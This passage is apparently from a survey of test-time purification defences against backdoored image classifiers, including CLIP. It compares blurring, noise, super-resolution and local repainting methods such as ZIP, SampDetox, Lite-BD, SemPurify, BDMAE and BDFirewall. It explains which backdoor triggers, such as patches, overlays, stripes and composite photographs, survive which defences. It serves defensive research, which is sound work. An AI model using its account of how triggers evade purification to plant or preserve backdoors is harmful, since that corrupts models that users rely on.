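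| Transformation | CA | ASR, BadNets | ASR, Blended | ASR, PhysicalBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur, kernel 2 | 84.05 | 7.55 | 26.11 | 22.88 |
| Blur, kernel 4 | 82.77 | 7.15 | 8.35 | 10.91 |
| Blur, kernel 8 | 72.38 | 13.41 | 7.69 | 19.43 |
| Greyscale | 70.52 | 10.79 | 99.40 | 17.51 |

Greyscale broke the BadNets patch but not the Blended overlay, probably because the overlay's pattern of light and dark remains after the colour is removed. A designer who had tested it only against BadNets and PhysicalBA would have thought greyscale a reasonable choice.

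These ASR figures seem to include images that belong to the target class, since the ASR and PA for Blended add up to 110% before any defence. Imagenette has ten classes, so if the model recognises about 80% of the target-class images, they add about 8 points to the ASR. If so, a kernel of 4 stopped the Blended trigger almost completely.

A kernel of 8 gave a higher ASR than a kernel of 4 for BadNets and PhysicalBA, most likely because heavy blurring causes misclassifications, some of them as the target label. In their main results for Imagenette, Shi and colleagues report a kernel of 2 for BadNets and 4 for the other two attacks. A user who doesn't know the attack has to choose one kernel, but here using 4 for all three attacks lowers CA against BadNets by only 1.3 points.

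Miah and Bi's complaint is too strong for ShrinkPad and ZIP. Both defenses' designers explained their choice of transformation and compared it with alternatives, although they used only a few attacks and one dataset.

### How visible a trigger is and how much noise it resists

Yang and colleagues based SampDetox on a larger study of one transformation, adding noise. They applied ten attacks to 200 random CIFAR-10 images and measured two things for each triggered image.

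They measured visibility with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of two images in small windows and averages the results. SSIM is 1 for identical images and can fall to −1. For a clean image *x*ᶜ and its triggered copy *x*ᵖ, they define the visibility of the trigger as

*v* = (1 − SSIM(*x*ᶜ, *x*ᵖ)) / 2,

so an invisible trigger has a *v* near 0.

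They measured a trigger's resistance to noise by mixing the triggered image *x*ᵖ with random noise *ε*, giving (1 − *η*)*x*ᵖ + *ηε*, and recording the share of noise *η* needed to change the label from the attacker's target. A larger *η* means a more robust trigger.

Yang and colleagues report that triggers with *v* below 0.13 had a robustness below 0.18, so light noise should break them. Triggers with a robustness of at least 0.18 were highly visible, which they define as *v* ≥ 0.13, so a defender should be able to find them. SampDetox therefore adds light noise everywhere and heavy noise only where it detects a likely trigger.

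These two observations make the same claim. If every trigger with low visibility has low robustness, then every trigger with high robustness has high visibility. One kind of trigger that is hard to see by this measure but resists noise would contradict both.

Li, Zhu and colleagues, who designed BDFirewall, argue that the BadNets patch is such a trigger. SSIM averages over the whole image, and a 3 × 3 patch covers less than 1% of a 32 × 32 image, so the patch barely changes the score. Yet it completely replaces the pixels it covers, and breaking it takes strong noise at that spot. They propose sorting triggers by how much they change the area they cover, and built a three-stage defence on that basis.

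Yang and colleagues' own figures partly support the objection. The researchers describe five of their ten attacks as visible, but three of these had an average *v* below 0.13, including BadNets at 0.052. The faint Blended overlay, which they call invisible, scored 0.067, higher than BadNets. The label-consistent attack had an average *v* of 0.121, just under the threshold, but the light-noise stage alone left an ASR of 34.75%.

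The two teams report conflicting results on BadNets itself. Both tested a 3 × 3 patch on CIFAR-10 with PreAct-ResNet18, added 20 steps of noise and removed it with a diffusion model. Yang and colleagues report that this cut the ASR to 6.61%, while Li, Zhu and colleagues report that it stayed at 95.03%, the same as with no defence. Twenty steps of the usual noise schedule add noise with a standard deviation of roughly 5 on the 0–255 brightness scale. That is about the weakest noise that Li, Zhai and colleagues tried, and it had no effect on their BadNets patch either. The two teams may have trained the networks or drawn the patches differently, but nobody has explained the gap. Until someone does, users can't count on light noise to break a small patch.

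In both papers, light noise left an ASR below 7% against WaNet and BppAttack, which use invisible triggers, and above 90% against SIG, which uses stripes.

Yang and colleagues also compared strong noise, ShrinkPad and blurring, each without restoration. The results below are percentages averaged over their ten attacks.

| Transformation | CA | PA | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 67.6 | 55.4 | 16.9 |
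| ShrinkPad | 71.0 | 64.1 | 5.3 |
| Blur | 63.6 | 54.7 | 8.0 |

ShrinkPad did best on all three scores, and noise had the worst ASR, mainly because it left SIG at 91%. Noise may still suit SampDetox, because diffusion models are built to remove noise and can repair much of the damage. A ranking of transformations tested alone can therefore be a poor guide to a defence that includes a restoration step.

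### Holding Lite-BD to the same standard

Miah and Bi compared more transformations than any of the earlier designers, but they tested each at only one strength.

| Purifier | Changes compared | Strengths tested | Attacks | Dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShrinkPad | Flip, shrink and pad, noise, four colour changes | Four for most | 3 | CIFAR-10 |
| ZIP | Blur, greyscale | Three for blur, one for greyscale | 3 | Imagenette |
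| SampDetox | Noise | Varied for each image | 10 | CIFAR-10 |
| Lite-BD | Ten | One each | 5 | CIFAR-10 |

Testing each transformation at only one strength makes the ranking hard to interpret. Shrinking a picture to half its width discards three quarters of its pixels, while a JPEG at quality 50 usually looks much like the original. Shrinking may have broken more triggers only because it was harsher, and a heavier blur or stronger compression might have come first. Strength made a large difference in ZIP, where widening the kernel from 2 to 4 pixels cut the ASR for Blended from 26.11% to 8.35%.

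The sample is also small. With 100 images, a measured ASR of 50% has a margin of error of about 10 points either way. That is precise enough to distinguish a transformation that works from one that does nothing, but not two that perform similarly. Miah and Bi also ranked the transformations by their reduction in ASR and did not measure PA in this study, so the ranking does not show which one best helps the model classify triggered images correctly.

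Averaging over attacks also hides failures. In the preliminary study, shrinking and enlarging had the best average over the five attacks used to choose it, including SIG. But when Miah and Bi later ran Lite-BD's version of it alone, on 1,000 images for each of nine attacks, the ASR was 95.3% for SIG and 94.4% for LF, though it was below 17% for the other seven. They had expected some triggers to survive this stage and added a second one for them.

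Results on one dataset can also be a poor guide to choosing a transformation for another. Against a 6 × 6 BadNets patch on CIFAR-10, the version of Lite-BD that uses the restoration network Real-ESRGAN cut the ASR to 2.4%, while SampDetox left it at 98.8% and ZIP at 100%. Against BadNets on German traffic signs, Lite-BD left it at 54.4%, ZIP at 50.6% and SampDetox at 24.2%. The two tests used different classifiers and restoration models, so the transformation may not explain the change in ranking.

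### What an adequate justification would include

To compare transformations fairly, the designer would test each at several strengths and compare the settings that lower clean accuracy (CA) by the same amount. The designer could, for example, adjust the blur, the shrinking and the compression until each lowers CA by three points, then see which gives the highest PA. This would distinguish a transformation that is good at breaking triggers from one that simply destroys more of the image. The comparison should include the restoration step that the finished defence will use.

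The designer should test triggers that vary in size, position and smoothness, and report each result separately. Patch size is an obvious property to vary. Shi and colleagues reported that ZIP cut the ASR of BadNets on CIFAR-10 to 5.53%, and Yang and colleagues measured 7.17% for ZIP against a 3 × 3 patch. Miah and Bi found that ZIP did not reduce the ASR at all with a 6 × 6 patch, and they suggest that the diffusion model rebuilt the larger patch. Testing patches from 2 to 8 pixels wide would show the size at which each transformation stops working.

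The comparison also needs more than one dataset and image size, and networks trained both with and without random shifts, since ShrinkPad's results seem to depend heavily on training. Testing a few thousand images per condition would reduce the margin of error to about two percentage points, and would be easy because bare transformations take little compute.

Finally, the designer should choose the transformation using one set of attacks and test the finished defence on others. All five attacks in Miah and Bi's preliminary study are among the ten in their main evaluation. Of the five new attacks, Poison-Ink had the highest ASR against Lite-BD with Real-ESRGAN on CIFAR-10, at 14.8%, and LIRA had the highest on traffic signs, at 51.5%.

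## Restoring the picture after the trigger is broken

Restoring the picture can recover much of the accuracy lost in a transformation. In Shi and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, blurring alone gave an average clean accuracy (CA) of 51.98% and poisoned accuracy (PA) of 48.25% across three attacks, while ZIP reached 77.23% and 72.47%.

A restoration model could undo the defence by putting the trigger back along with the detail. The ZIP, SampDetox and Lite-BD papers all give much the same reason for not expecting this. The model learned from ordinary pictures, so it fills gaps with what they contain, such as fur, brickwork or sky. Ordinary pictures are unlikely to contain triggers such as a small mosaic or a film of coloured noise. Miah and Bi call triggers "out-of-distribution" for the networks they use, meaning unlike anything in the training images.

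This premise applies only to what the transformation removed. Any part of the trigger that survives is in the picture given to the restoration model, which will normally treat it as part of the scene. ZIP's mathematics separates the two cases exactly.

### How ZIP divides the picture

Write the trigger as a change *p* to the pixels, so that the triggered image is *x* + *p*. Call ZIP's blur, which replaces each small square of pixels with its average, **A**. A second operation, **A**† (the pseudo-inverse of **A**), copies each average back into every pixel of its square. Doing one after the other gives a blocky picture of the original size, and any image splits into two parts:

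*x* = **A**†**A***x* + (**I** − **A**†**A**)*x*

Here **I** leaves the image unchanged. The first part is the blocky picture and the second is the detail that averaging removed.

A square of four pixels with brightness (100, 120, 90, 110) has an average of 105, so the blocky part is (105, 105, 105, 105) and the detail is (−5, 15, −15, 5). The table shows what happens to three possible triggers.

| Trigger *p* | Triggered pixels | Average | Trigger left after averaging, **A**†**A***p* |
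|---|---|---|---|
| (8, −8, 8, −8) | (108, 112, 98, 102) | 105 | (0, 0, 0, 0) |
| (8, 8, 8, 8) | (108, 128, 98, 118) | 113 | (8, 8, 8, 8) |
| (8, 0, 0, 0) | (108, 120, 90, 110) | 107 | (2, 2, 2, 2) |

The alternating trigger vanishes, because its ups and downs cancel. The uniform one survives whole. A trigger on a single pixel spreads over the square at a quarter of its strength. (Greyscale, ZIP's other transformation, works the same way, with the three colour values of a pixel in place of the four pixels.)

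ZIP then starts its diffusion model from random noise. At each step, the model predicts the noise in the current image, which gives an estimate of the finished picture. ZIP keeps the fine detail of that estimate but replaces its blocky part with that of the user's image, then moves on to the next, less noisy step. The result should preserve the information that survived the blur, with the diffusion model supplying only the rest.

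The leftover trigger follows directly. The purified image takes its blocky part from the triggered input, and that part is **A**†**A**(*x* + *p*) = **A**†**A***x* + **A**†**A***p*. Suppose the diffusion model does its job perfectly and supplies exactly the missing detail, (**I** − **A**†**A**)*x*. Adding the two gives

purified image = *x* + **A**†**A***p*

So even a perfect restoration model returns the true picture plus whatever part of the trigger survived averaging.

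Shi and colleagues reach the same expression with an extra error term that averages to zero in every square. They also prove that the error remaining after averaging stays small at each step. The proof does not limit errors in the fine detail, where a diffusion model could rebuild a trigger.

### Loosening the guidance

A user doesn't know *p*, so ZIP, Shi and colleagues' method, can't subtract **A**†**A***p*. It ignores the term, partly because the term has little effect at first. The diffusion equations multiply it by √*ᾱ*ₜ, where *ᾱ*ₜ measures how much of the picture is present at step *t*. Because *ᾱ*ₜ rises from near 0 in pure noise to near 1 in a finished image, the leftover trigger has more effect as the picture takes shape.

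To limit this, ZIP gradually relies less on the blurred picture. At each step it mixes the guided image *x̂*ₜ with the image *x*ₜ that the diffusion model produced by itself:

*x̃*ₜ = (1 − *ᾱ*ₜ^λ) *x̂*ₜ + *ᾱ*ₜ^λ *x*ₜ

The designer chooses λ. When *ᾱ*ₜ is 0.9, the unguided image has a weight of 81% with λ = 2 and 35% with λ = 10. A small λ therefore loosens the guidance on the diffusion model earlier, but may reduce accuracy on clean images. Shi and colleagues set λ to 2 against Blended and to 10 against the two patch attacks, so the best λ, like the best kernel size, depends on the attack.

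The mixing seems to matter a great deal against overlays. The table gives results for Blended on Imagenette, in percent. DiffPure, by Nie and colleagues, adds some noise and removes it with no further guidance. DDNM, an image-restoration method, uses the same split as ZIP but keeps the blurred picture throughout.

| Defence | CA | PA | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.14 | 10.19 | 99.85 |
| Blur | 78.95 | 25.57 | 79.41 |
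| Blur, then DiffPure | 75.89 | 73.98 | 13.53 |
| Blur, then DDNM | 85.37 | 15.46 | 93.37 |
| ZIP | 81.42 | 78.36 | 8.35 |

Blurring had not broken this trigger. DDNM restored clean images best, but it also made the trigger stronger than it was after blurring. ZIP lost about four points of clean accuracy but removed the trigger. The diffusion model, more than the blur, broke the trigger, and it could do so because ZIP let it depart from the blurred picture. This differs from the usual account, in which the transformation breaks the trigger and the diffusion model repairs the picture.

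Against the BadNets patch the choice made little difference, with an ASR of 9.14% for DDNM and 7.55% for ZIP.

### SampDetox adds noise twice

SampDetox's noising formula is the standard one for diffusion models:

*x*ₜ = √*ᾱ*ₜ *x*₀ + √(1 − *ᾱ*ₜ) *z*

Here *x*₀ is the image and *z* is random Gaussian noise. With the 1,000-step schedule that Yang and colleagues use, 120 steps add noise with a standard deviation of about 25 brightness levels out of 255, roughly five times as much as 20 steps. The method runs as follows:

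1. Add 20 steps of noise to the whole image and remove it with the diffusion model.
2. Compare the result with the original around each pixel, using the SSIM score, to map where the picture changed most.
3. Add noise to the result of the first step, pixel by pixel, with up to 120 steps where the change was greatest and little elsewhere.
4. Run the diffusion model down from step 120. A pixel that received 50 steps of noise stays as it is until the count reaches 50, and from then on the model denoises it too.

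The method relies twice on the premise about restoration models. In the first round, the diffusion model should fail to reproduce a visible trigger, which reveals the trigger's position. In the second, it should not rebuild the trigger. Yang and colleagues prove that triggered regions change more than clean ones, but they assume most of what they needed to prove, namely that the network predicts noise less accurately on trigger pixels because its training images contained no triggers.

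Anyone reimplementing SampDetox should check the third step against the released code. The published algorithm multiplies the 120 steps by the similarity score itself, which would put the strongest noise on the pixels that changed least, but the method described in the text requires the weakest noise there.

### What the noise theorem leaves open

Yang and colleagues support the use of noise with a theorem about Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how easily one can tell two probability distributions apart and is zero when they are identical. Take a clean image *x*ᶜ and its triggered copy *x*ᵖ, and add *t* steps of noise to each. The divergence between the two noisy versions is

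KL = *ᾱ*ₜ ‖*x*ᶜ − *x*ᵖ‖² / (2(1 − *ᾱ*ₜ))

where ‖*x*ᶜ − *x*ᵖ‖² is the sum of the squared pixel differences. Each step lowers *ᾱ*ₜ, so each step lowers the divergence. Removing the noise afterwards can't reverse this, because no process that treats both images alike can make them easier to tell apart.

The theorem does not specify how much noise is enough. Suppose a 3 × 3 patch changes every colour value it covers by 100 levels. By the formula, the divergence is about 4,700 after 20 steps and still about 200 after 120. At either noise level, someone who knew the patch could tell the two versions apart almost without error, because this becomes hard only when the divergence falls well below 1. Noise of this strength can therefore disable the trigger only if the classifier is much worse at detecting the patch than such a person, which only an experiment can show.

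The formula also applies to any two pictures, so noise makes a cat and a dog harder to tell apart in the same way. The theorem does not imply that the trigger will disappear before the animal does.

Yang and colleagues therefore chose the two noise levels by experiment. Across the invisible triggers they tried, the average ASR was 27.58% with 5 steps in the first round and 1.73% with 20. Using 40 steps did not reduce the ASR further but lowered CA from 90.65% to 82.30%. For visible triggers, raising the limit in the second round from 40 to 120 steps reduced the ASR from 30.07% to 2.34%. Raising it further to 250 only lowered PA, from 85.22% to 77.03%.

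They also ran the stages separately. The first pair of columns below shows the results of both rounds of noise without denoising. All figures are percentages for CIFAR-10.

| Attack | Noise only, PA | Noise only, ASR | First round, PA | First round, ASR | Both rounds, PA | Both rounds, ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIG | 17.16 | 15.89 | 9.48 | 92.33 | 65.06 | 11.03 |
| TrojanNN | 45.89 | 5.68 | 35.51 | 46.86 | 89.95 | 1.86 |
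| BadNets | 49.71 | 3.93 | 88.15 | 6.61 | 90.15 | 2.11 |
| WaNet | 43.73 | 5.38 | 88.91 | 5.60 | 88.92 | 5.59 |

The noise in the first round was too weak to hide SIG's stripes, so the diffusion model preserved them with the rest of the picture. The second round cut the ASR from 92.33% to 11.03%. PA stayed almost 19 points below CA, perhaps because the stripes cover the whole image and the strong noise had to cover it all too. Removing TrojanNN's trigger, here a picture of a white apple, also required the second round.

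Making the diffusion model jump several steps at once can save time, but researchers have reported different effects on the picture. Li and colleagues, whose BDFirewall uses light noise and diffusion against faint triggers, found that PA fell steadily as they reduced the number of jumps to five and then one. Yang and colleagues found that their scores hardly changed when they jumped 20 steps at a time, which would leave one jump in the first round and six in the second.

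### Super-resolution in place of diffusion

A super-resolution network enlarges a picture and generates plausible fine detail. It needs only one pass, whereas a diffusion model needs many. In the first stage of Lite-BD, Miah and Bi shrink the image and then restore it with a super-resolution network. One version uses Real-ESRGAN, which quadruples the width and height, and the other uses SwinIR, which doubles them. If a 32 × 32 image has been reduced to 16 × 16, SwinIR returns it to its original size, but Real-ESRGAN produces a 64 × 64 image that the defence then has to shrink again.

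Shrinking an image averages its pixels, and ZIP's algebra gives a good idea of which triggers will survive this. If a trigger's stripes form six waves across a 32-pixel image, averaging neighbouring columns in pairs leaves 83% of their strength, and averaging in fours leaves about a third. The stripes are still clear in the small picture, so they are also clear in the larger one that the super-resolution network produces. This is probably why SIG and the smooth LF trigger survived the first stage, after which the model correctly classified only 4.4% of images with the SIG trigger and 7.5% of those with the LF trigger.

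The choice of restoration network matters, even between two trained on ordinary pictures. With both stages running, the Trojan attack on German traffic signs (which Yang and colleagues call TrojanNN) had an ASR of 12.5% with Real-ESRGAN and 83.0% with SwinIR. For WaNet on the same dataset, the ASR was 21.8% with Real-ESRGAN and 3.8% with SwinIR. Some of the difference may come from the second stage.

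### SemPurify describes the picture first

A blurred picture could have come from several originals, and a restoration model may produce the wrong one. Yu and colleagues noticed that ZIP sometimes altered people, parachutes and statues in the foreground of overlaid images. Their method, SemPurify, records what is in the picture before blurring it and uses that record to guide the restoration.

The Recognize Anything Model (RAM), a tagging network, first converts the image into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that describe its visual features. From these it produces tags such as "clock", "building" and "church". SemPurify then blurs the image and passes it, along with the tags and embeddings, to Stable Diffusion, a model that generates pictures from text. The tags serve as the text prompt, the embeddings enter through added layers, and the blurred image enters through ControlNet, an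 attachment that makes the generated picture follow a given layout.

Training keeps Stable Diffusion's own weights fixed and adjusts only the added parts, which learn to help it predict noise. Yu and colleagues used a version that other researchers had already trained for super-resolution and did not adapt it to their test datasets.

The record comes from the unpurified image, so it could carry the trigger around the blur. Tags are fairly safe in this respect. RAM has not learned the backdoor, and so has no reason to name the target label. In one example, a patch made the classifier call a church a dog, and the patch's only effect on the tags was to add "daylight" and "lead to". Embeddings hold much more visual detail. Yu and colleagues tested the two separately on Imagenette against an overlaid cartoon elephant:

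| Guidance | CA (%) | PA (%) | ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings only | 73.42 | 72.58 | 6.96 |
| Tags only | 56.78 | 60.22 | 0.31 |
| Both | 79.36 | 77.65 | 6.11 |

With tags only, the trigger almost never worked, but the model also recognised far fewer pictures. The embeddings preserve more of the picture and apparently some of the trigger. For WaNet, adding tags to the embeddings lowered PA from 82.70% to 76.91%. The main results give 82.34% for what should be the same setting, so it is unclear whether the tags lower PA.

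Averaged over five attacks, SemPurify had the highest PA on all three datasets:

| Defence | CIFAR-10, ASR | CIFAR-10, PA | Traffic signs, ASR | Traffic signs, PA | Imagenette, ASR | Imagenette, PA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.89 | 10.08 | 99.77 | 5.90 | 89.92 | 18.82 |
| ZIP | 2.73 | 71.71 | 6.77 | 75.29 | 6.61 | 78.79 |
| SampDetox | 0.90 | 74.45 | 5.27 | 46.98 | 29.44 | 59.05 |
| SemPurify | 1.19 | 85.00 | 2.35 | 85.76 | 3.18 | 82.57 |

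ZIP and SemPurify both begin with a blur, and on CIFAR-10 their ASRs differ by less than two points. The 13-point gap in PA must therefore come mostly from better image restoration. On Imagenette, where the images are larger and keep more usable detail after a blur, the gap is only four points. SampDetox's poor average there comes largely from one attack, an overlay of random noise, which kept an ASR of 97.71%. Yu and colleagues could still see the noise in an image that SampDetox had purified.

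### CLIP and image-to-image models

Yu and colleagues also tested SemPurify on CLIP, a model that can classify a picture by finding the text label that matches it best. The attack, BadCLIP, uses an invisible perturbation as its trigger. On Caltech101, a set of pictures of 101 kinds of object, SemPurify cut the ASR from 98.30% to 0.20% and raised PA from 2.60% to 91.30%. On OxfordPets, a set of pictures of cat and dog breeds, the ASR fell from 99.30% to 3.20% and PA rose from 5.50% to 93.30%.

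Restoration contributed little to the first of these results, since ShrinkPad, which restores nothing, reached an ASR of 0.90% and a PA of 91.00% on Caltech101. OxfordPets was a harder test, and ShrinkPad left an ASR of 47.90% there. But SampDetox came within about a point of SemPurify on both scores, so the tags and embeddings added little to what a diffusion model could already do.

The last test used a backdoored super-resolution network called EDSR. It enlarges ordinary pictures correctly, but when the input carries the trigger, it outputs an image the attacker chose, in this case a black bug. Yu and colleagues scored the defence with two SSIM measures. Clean similarity compares the output for a purified clean input with the correct enlargement, and should be high. Poison similarity compares the output for a purified triggered input with the attacker's image, and should be low.

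| Defence | Clean similarity | Poison similarity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| BDMAE | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| ZIP | 0.69 | 0.38 |
| DataElixir | 0.61 | 0.21 |
| SampDetox | 0.66 | 0.27 |
| SemPurify | 0.78 | 0.20 |

SemPurify did best on both scores, though it still lost some quality on clean pictures, where the user presumably wanted a faithful enlargement. Neither score corresponds to PA. A triggered input that came out as a grey smear would have a low poison similarity, so the figures don't show how often the user got the right picture back. The attack also matters to designers who use super-resolution to restore images, because the restoration network could itself have a backdoor.

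### When the trigger survives restoration

Some triggers are ordinary content. In the composite backdoor attack (CBA), the attacker joins two natural photographs and uses the combination as the trigger. Because both halves are natural, nothing leads a diffusion model to leave out either one. Yang and colleagues found that SampDetox only cut the ASR on CIFAR-10 from 90.17% to 37.28%, with a PA of 38.45%. They expect the same difficulty with physical objects used as triggers if the diffusion model has learned to generate those objects.

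A natural appearance is not enough to protect a trigger, though. SampDetox cut the ASR of Refool, whose trigger resembles a reflection in glass, to 1.72%. Light noise disabled this fragile trigger, even if the diffusion model rebuilt some of it. A trigger survives only if it gets through the transformation and remains in the restored picture, or if the restoration model would put it back.

These two routes are hard to separate in published results. Yu and colleagues tested overlays of random noise and of cartoons, with the cartoons mixed in at half the strength of the noise. On Imagenette, the cartoon still had a higher ASR than the noise, at 15.77% compared with 4.58% against ZIP and 6.11% compared with 0.28% against SemPurify. A diffusion model may well have learned to draw cartoons, which could explain the difference. But cartoons also have large areas of flat colour, which a blur leaves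 unchanged, so the restoration model may not be the cause.

Miah and Bi suspect that the diffusion models in ZIP and SampDetox rebuild the 6 × 6 BadNets patch, but the same doubt applies here. In ZIP's case, the blur may never have removed the patch. If the blur averages 2 × 2 squares, a 2 × 2 patch that fills one square becomes a single flat colour. But a 6 × 6 patch always contains at least four whole squares, and their averages preserve its coarse pattern. The diffusion model would then be copying a patch that was still in its input.

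A designer can tell whether the transformation or the restoration is at fault by classifying the transformed images before restoring them. If the attack success rate (ASR) is already high, the transformation is too weak. If it is low and rises after restoration, the restoration model is rebuilding the trigger, and the designer should try a different model or looser guidance. DDNM partly shows this rise in the Blended test on Imagenette. Miah and Bi give only the final figures for ZIP and SampDetox, so either explanation could be right for those two.

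## Finding and repairing only the part of the image that holds the trigger

If a trigger patch survives blurring, the restoration model may well copy it into the result. Cutting the patch out and repainting the hole avoids this. It also leaves the rest of the image unchanged, so the served model should lose less accuracy on clean images. However, the user has to find the trigger without ever having seen it.

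### Looking for the pixels that decide the answer

A trigger that works on any picture has to influence the model's answer more than everything else in the picture, so a map of the most influential pixels should show where the trigger is. *Februus* (2019) draws this map with GradCAM, a tool that reads the network's gradients. It then removes the most influential region and fills the gap with a generative adversarial network, an older kind of image generator. An API customer can't use Februus because GradCAM needs access to the model's internals.

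The map also highlights a region when the image has no trigger. Sun, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Mask and Restore*, tested Februus on face recognition with two newer versions of GradCAM. Poisoned accuracy (PA) was about 89%, but clean accuracy (CA) fell from 95.5% to about 65%, probably because Februus erased the features the model used to recognise each person.

*Salient Conditional Diffusion for Defending Against Backdoor Attacks* (May, Tatro and colleagues, 2023) introduces Sancdifi, which builds a similar map using only the model's outputs. It hides random parts of the picture 2,000 times and records how the model's scores change, so the API has to return scores as well as a label. Sancdifi selects the most influential 5% of pixels for each of the five likeliest labels and adds 300 steps of noise to them. A diffusion model then rebuilds those pixels, using the untouched ones as a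 guide. Afterwards, Sancdifi treats the rest of the picture more lightly, with 100 steps.

Concentrating the noise greatly reduced the loss of clean accuracy (CA). On CIFAR-100, which resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes, 300 steps of noise over the whole picture lowered CA by 47 points, while Sancdifi lowered it by 10. (Another table in the paper gives 18 points for what seems to be the same setting.) Both methods cut the attack success rate (ASR) of BadNets to 1% or less.

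May and colleagues added the lighter treatment to handle triggers that cover the whole image. Against an invisible, image-wide version of BadNets, adding it lowered the attack success rate (ASR) from 84% to 20%. Extending it to 150 steps cut the ASR to 3% but raised the loss of clean accuracy from 5 points to 15. Februus, which repaints only one area, had an ASR of 88% against the same kind of trigger on CIFAR-10.

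### BDMAE's search by hiding squares

Sun and colleagues wanted a method that needed only the predicted label. They used a masked autoencoder, a network trained to fill in missing parts of pictures, which can rebuild a recognisable picture with three quarters of it hidden. Their method, BDMAE, divides the picture into a grid of 14 × 14 squares and works as follows:

1. Hide a random 75% of the squares, let the autoencoder fill them in, and repeat with other random choices.
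2. Give each square two scores. One measures how much the restored square differs from the original, using SSIM, and the other measures how often hiding that square went with a change of label.
3. Hide connected groups of high-scoring squares, since most triggers are continuous shapes. Raise the scores of the hidden squares if the label changes, and lower them if it doesn't.
4. Repaint the squares with the highest scores, up to about a quarter of the picture.

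The SSIM score is better at finding large, complicated triggers, and the label score is better at finding small ones.

On CIFAR-10, BDMAE raised average PA against local triggers from 0.9% to 91.1% and lowered CA by less than a percentage point. On 100 classes from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, CA fell from 82.3% to 69.5%, below the PA of 73.9%. The likely reason, as with Februus, is that BDMAE repaints areas that change the label when hidden, and in a clean image these are parts of the object rather than a trigger.

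### When the trigger has no edges

Shi and colleagues compared BDMAE with their own method, ZIP, on CIFAR-10. The figures are percentages.

| Attack | ASR, no defence | ASR, BDMAE | ASR, ZIP | CA, BDMAE | CA, ZIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99.98 | 1.12 | 5.53 | 81.44 | 78.97 |
| Blended | 99.96 | 99.88 | 7.75 | 78.57 | 72.62 |

BDMAE beat ZIP on both scores against the patch but did almost nothing against the overlay. Shi and colleagues explain that the overlay isn't confined to one region, so BDMAE can't find a suitable area to mask. Repainting a quarter of the picture would leave three quarters of the overlay in place. The autoencoder also restores squares using others that carry the overlay, so it may reproduce the pattern, and then no square looks unusual.

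Sun and colleagues say they limited BDMAE to local triggers, and they suggest transforming the whole image first if the trigger may cover it. In their tests, the trigger for the "Blended" attack is a faint patch of noise in the lower right corner. BDMAE cut the ASR of this version from 68.4% to 14.3% on ten ImageNet classes. The two papers' results for "Blended" do not conflict, because they tested different triggers under the same name.

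A local trigger can have several separate pieces. BDMAE worked well against the label-consistent attack, which puts a small checkerboard in each corner, and fairly well against the input-aware attack, which draws different coloured curves or shapes on each picture, often in several fragments. On CIFAR-10, BDMAE reduced the input-aware attack's ASR from 98.4% to between 10% and 13%.

Researchers still use BDMAE for comparison. *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (2026) keeps only the SSIM score when adapting it to models that take images and text, presumably because these models answer in sentences and so give no single label to compare.

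### BDFirewall's three kinds of trigger

Li, Zhu and colleagues designed BDFirewall to repair patches locally while also treating overlays. They sort triggers by how each one affects the pixels it covers, and treat each class differently.

| Class | Effect on the pixels | Attacks tested | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-visibility | Replaces them | BadNets, input-aware, TrojanNN, label-consistent | Cut out and repaint |
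| Semi-visibility | Mixes in a faint pattern, usually over the whole picture | Blended, LF, SIG | Estimate the pattern and subtract it |
| Low-visibility | Changes them almost imperceptibly | WaNet, BppAttack, ISSBA, WaveAttack | Add light noise and remove it |

ISSBA uses a network to hide different noise in each picture. WaveAttack alters a picture's wavelet components, which describe its detail at several scales.

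For patch triggers, Li and colleagues train a segmentation network, which assigns each pixel to a category. They take clean pictures similar to those in the task, paste on random triangles, squares and circles filled with mosaics, noise or plain colour, and train the network to mark the area that is still clean. Another network repaints the rest. Pasted shapes stand out because neighbouring pixels in an ordinary picture tend to be related. When the label-consistent attack's black-and-white grid lay on a dark background, the segmentation network identified only the white squares as pasted. This did no harm, because repainting the black squares to match the background would have left them black.

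For overlays, they reverse the usual idea of noise. A denoising network normally removes noise to recover a picture, but here it treats the picture as the noise and recovers the trigger. If *c* is the clean picture and Δ the overlaid pattern, the training image is

*x* = (1 − *w*)*c* + *w*Δ

with a random *w* between 0.1 and 0.4. The network learns to output the pattern when there is one and solid black (zero) when there isn't. BDFirewall then subtracts this output from the picture.

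Following the published training formula literally would remove too much from the image. Suppose a clean pixel has a brightness of 100, the pattern Δ has 200 at that point, and *w* is 0.2. The blended pixel is then 120. The formula trains the network to output Δ itself, but subtracting 200 from 120 would give a negative brightness. Subtracting the faint version, *w*Δ = 40, gives 80, which is a little too dark because the exact correction is 20. Li and colleagues' displayed outputs are so faint that the paper magnifies them threefold, so their network probably produces something close to the faint version. Anyone rebuilding BDFirewall should check which version their network produces.

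For the faintest triggers, BDFirewall uses light noise in much the same way as the first round of SampDetox.

### Why BDFirewall needs all three treatments

Li and colleagues switched the treatments on and off on CIFAR-10. The table gives the ASR in percent.

| Treatment | BadNets | Blended | SIG | BppAttack | WaNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.03 | 99.92 | 99.27 | 99.77 | 89.71 |
| Cut out and repaint | 0.92 | 99.43 | 99.92 | 99.70 | 89.68 |
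| Estimate and subtract | 94.91 | 26.14 | 14.94 | 76.04 | 59.73 |
| Light noise | 95.03 | 53.14 | 98.88 | 1.02 | 1.35 |
| All three | 2.38 | 4.01 | 1.95 | 1.27 | 2.77 |

Cutting out and repainting failed against Blended, as BDMAE had, even though it finds triggers differently and never queries the protected model. The failure therefore seems to come from local repair itself rather than a fault in BDMAE's search. Subtraction removed most of the overlays, and light noise dealt with much of what remained.

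The order of the steps also matters. When Li and colleagues added the noise first, the attack success rate (ASR) of BadNets rose from 2.38% to about 25%, because denoising smooths the sharp edges that the segmentation network uses to find a patch. When they added the noise after repainting but before subtraction, the ASR of Blended rose from 4.01% to 26.32%.

A user who doesn't know the trigger has to apply all three treatments to every image, which does some unnecessary damage. Against BadNets, repainting alone gave a PA of 90.67%, but adding the other two lowered it to 84.73%.

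### Results on eleven attacks

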